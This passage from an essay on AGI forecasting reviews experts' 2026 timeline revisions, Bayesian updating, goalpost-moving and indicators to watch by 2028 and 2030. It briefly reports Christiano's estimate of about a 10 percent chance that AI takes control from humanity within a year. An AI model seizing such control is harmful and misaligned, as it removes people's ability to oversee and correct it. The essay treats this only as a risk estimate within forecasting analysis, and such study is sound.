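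This argument supports a wide range better than it supports any particular median. Weighting experts equally ignores their track records, and the cautious ones have recently predicted AI's abilities less accurately. A very wide range is also hard to prove wrong. Nearly any outcome would fit Ord's middle 80 percent, which runs from 3 to 100 years, so people who adopt broad timelines should also say how likely they think AGI is by particular years.

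The two ends of the public debate are now close enough to average. Someone who trusted Erdil and Kokotajlo equally would see at least a 35 percent chance that AI better than any human expert arrives before 2029. According to Patel, both men thought their estimates weren't hugely different and that either one warranted a serious plan.

### Who changed their forecasts in 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. By November he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible. AI's progress in mathematics did most to change his mind. In 2024 AI could barely solve any problems in a school mathematics competition, and two years later it solved a Millennium problem. Ord had objected that AI shows very little sign of asking deep questions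 or founding new fields. Patel answered that AI had solved the Millennium problem without being able to do either.

He then argued that AI research needs those abilities even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians mainly want understanding, which a long list of settled conjectures only partly gives them, while an AI company mainly wants a recipe that trains a better model, and it can test each candidate. The argument is good, but it has a weakness: checking a proof takes few resources, while testing a training recipe can take a great many chips.

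Patel also cited OpenAI's figures on its researchers' use of AI. The heaviest tenth of users increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. These figures measure how much AI the researchers used, and are a weaker guide to how much they got out of it.

In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviewed the head of the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation. Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI and has recently joined its board, but he was speaking for himself. He gave superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if developers don't slow down. He thought that what had been a hypothetical future risk was now a severe risk for the next 6 to 12 months.

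The 10 percent in the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is Christiano's estimate of the chance that AI takes control from humanity within a year. A reader could easily mistake it for his estimate of the chance of superintelligence. The takeover estimate is lower because developers might take precautions and because superintelligence might arrive without taking over.

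Later in November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. That is the early end of a range, so the median could still be much later.

In an earlier, smaller and more explicit revision, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15 percent to just under 30. That multiplies the odds by about 2.4, well below the factor of eight in the example. The main reason was AI's success at very large programming jobs that needed few new ideas and whose results could be checked easily and with few resources. The post described its percentages as unstable guesses.

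These revisions don't all count as separate evidence. Patel, Cotra and the AI Futures Project all relied on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write his essay. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) said that Christiano's interview gave him further reason to expect transformative events within months. If four such revisions were independent and each doubled the odds, together they would multiply them by 16. If they all rest on one report, they should move the odds about as much as the report alone would, plus a little more because well-informed readers found it convincing.

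### Williams on responsible scepticism

Dan Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, tried in his November essay to work out what they can still reasonably believe. The responsible sceptic he describes accepts that AI has improved quickly. This sceptic doesn't call it fancy autocomplete, confidently predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce.

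Williams starts from the principle that crazy things rarely happen, so claims about the largest and fastest change in history need extraordinary evidence. But he knows of no argument that refutes the people who expect superintelligence soon. Sceptics therefore have to accept that those people might be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. He adds that the best sceptical arguments concern how fast and how far AI will advance, not the direction it is heading.

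A sceptic can easily concede the direction, since it is equally consistent with AGI in 2030 and in 2070. Admitting that the other side might be right is more demanding, because the sceptic should then be willing to say how likely that is. A government that accepts a figure of 10 or 20 percent has to prepare for that possibility.

The principle that crazy things rarely happen also belongs in the starting probabilities. In the example, it is a reason to start the fast model at 20 percent instead of 50. Someone who updates to 35 percent for AGI by 2032 and then lowers that figure because the claim is extraordinary has counted the same reason twice.

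### Moving the goalposts

Under probability theory, anyone who would treat AI's failure on a test as evidence that AGI is far off must treat success as evidence that it is nearer. They can't decide after AI passes that the test was never a good one. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2032 a 14 percent chance and thinks AI has a 30 percent chance of passing a certain test this year. If failure would lower their estimate to 10 percent, success has to raise it to about 23 percent, because the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, must average 14 percent. Anyone who cited AI's failures in mathematics as a reason to expect a long wait should therefore have raised their estimate of an early arrival when those failures stopped.

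People sometimes learn that a test was poor, and then they should discount earlier failures on it too. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley can see roughly where it begins, but once they reach the mist they can disagree about whether they are inside it. A February article in *Nature* argued that existing AI already counted as AGI. Ord used a stricter standard but agreed that the question was open to debate.

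Writing predictions down beforehand helps, but it doesn't settle every dispute. According to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra at first thought AI had clearly disproved her January prediction about top mathematics journals, but when she checked, the result was more ambiguous.

### Overreacting to the latest report

The same arithmetic limits how far a striking report should move anyone who already thought it likely. Cotra noted that, days before METR published its assessment, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Suppose a reader gave SAR in 2027 a 30 percent chance, thought METR was 75 percent likely to find a large acceleration, and would have lowered their estimate to 15 percent if METR hadn't found one. The finding should raise their estimate only to 35 percent. Mowshowitz made the point less formally by asking what people had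 expected a report from inside Anthropic to contain.

Readers also tend to pass on the more alarming half of a report. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Reacting quickly also leaves less time for checking. Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Less than three months earlier, the group had reported only slightly shorter timelines.

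Changing direction can be reasonable. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, according to the AI Futures Project, before he moved his forecasts earlier again after the evidence of 2026. But there is a limit to how much a sensible forecast should swing. Suppose a forecaster starts at probability p, squares each later change, and adds up the squares until the question is settled, including the final jump to 0 or 1. The total should average p × (1 − p), which is 0.12 for someone who starts at 14 percent. A move from 14 to 35 percent adds 0.044, more than a third of that average. Someone who makes that move and reverses it several times is probably reacting to noise.

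### What to look for by 2028 and 2030

An observation helps us choose between two forecasters only if they expected different results. Erdil expects AI to beat any game on Steam and fold laundry by the end of 2027, and Kokotajlo expects much more, so success at those tasks wouldn't help us choose between them. Failure would count against both and in favour of people who expect human-level AI to take much longer.

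By the end of 2028:

| What to look at | Favours early AGI | Favours the default view |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has arrived | Nothing close to SAR |
| METR's 80% time horizon on software | About 670 hours or more | Under about 70 hours |
| OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal work | About 18 hours or more | Under about 2½ hours |
| Designing new tests of AI | METR's staff find AI's designs useful | They still find none useful |
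| Everyday abilities | AI masters unfamiliar games as fast as people do | AI still can't beat many games on Steam, and robots fold laundry slowly |

The hours come from extending the latest figures, assuming they double every four months for early AGI and every seven months for the default view. The internal figure starts from Naam's estimate of 12 minutes in October 2026. It may prove more useful than METR's because METR already had too few long tasks in May.

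By the end of 2030:

| What to look at | Favours early AGI | Favours the default view |
|---|---|---|
| AGI itself | More than half of LEAP's experts agree that it exists | Most of them still expect it after 2045 |
| Remote jobs | AI does most of them from start to finish, including dealing with clients | AI passes tidy tests but still needs a person in most jobs |
| Progress once computing power grows more slowly | AI keeps improving at least as fast as in 2026 | Progress slows along with computing power |
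| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue | More than $5 trillion a year | Less than $1.6 trillion a year |

Erdil's assumption gives the lower revenue figure if revenue starts at $115 billion in September 2026, is tripling each year at that point, and then grows 30 percent more slowly after each doubling. The higher figure also allows for some slowdown, since four more years of tripling would take revenue above $9 trillion.

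SAR is the most informative item for 2028. Suppose the fast model gives it a 75 percent chance of arriving by then and the slow model gives it 10 percent. The person in the example, who now gives the fast model a 67 percent probability, would raise that to 94 percent if SAR arrived and lower it to 36 percent if it didn't. If 2027 and 2028 passed without SAR, that would therefore undo much of the recent update.

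If companies paused for a long time, a missed forecast date would be weak evidence about how hard AGI is to build. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but some people are calling for one. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research from theft, and Constantin reported that he told an audience, "I think they should stop that right now". Companies have already restricted some of their work for safety reasons. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that in October, OpenAI said it would no longer train its most advanced models on the live internet, citing significant risks. Forecasters who expect SAR in 2027 should say now how large a slowdown would excuse a miss, or they too will be changing the test afterwards.
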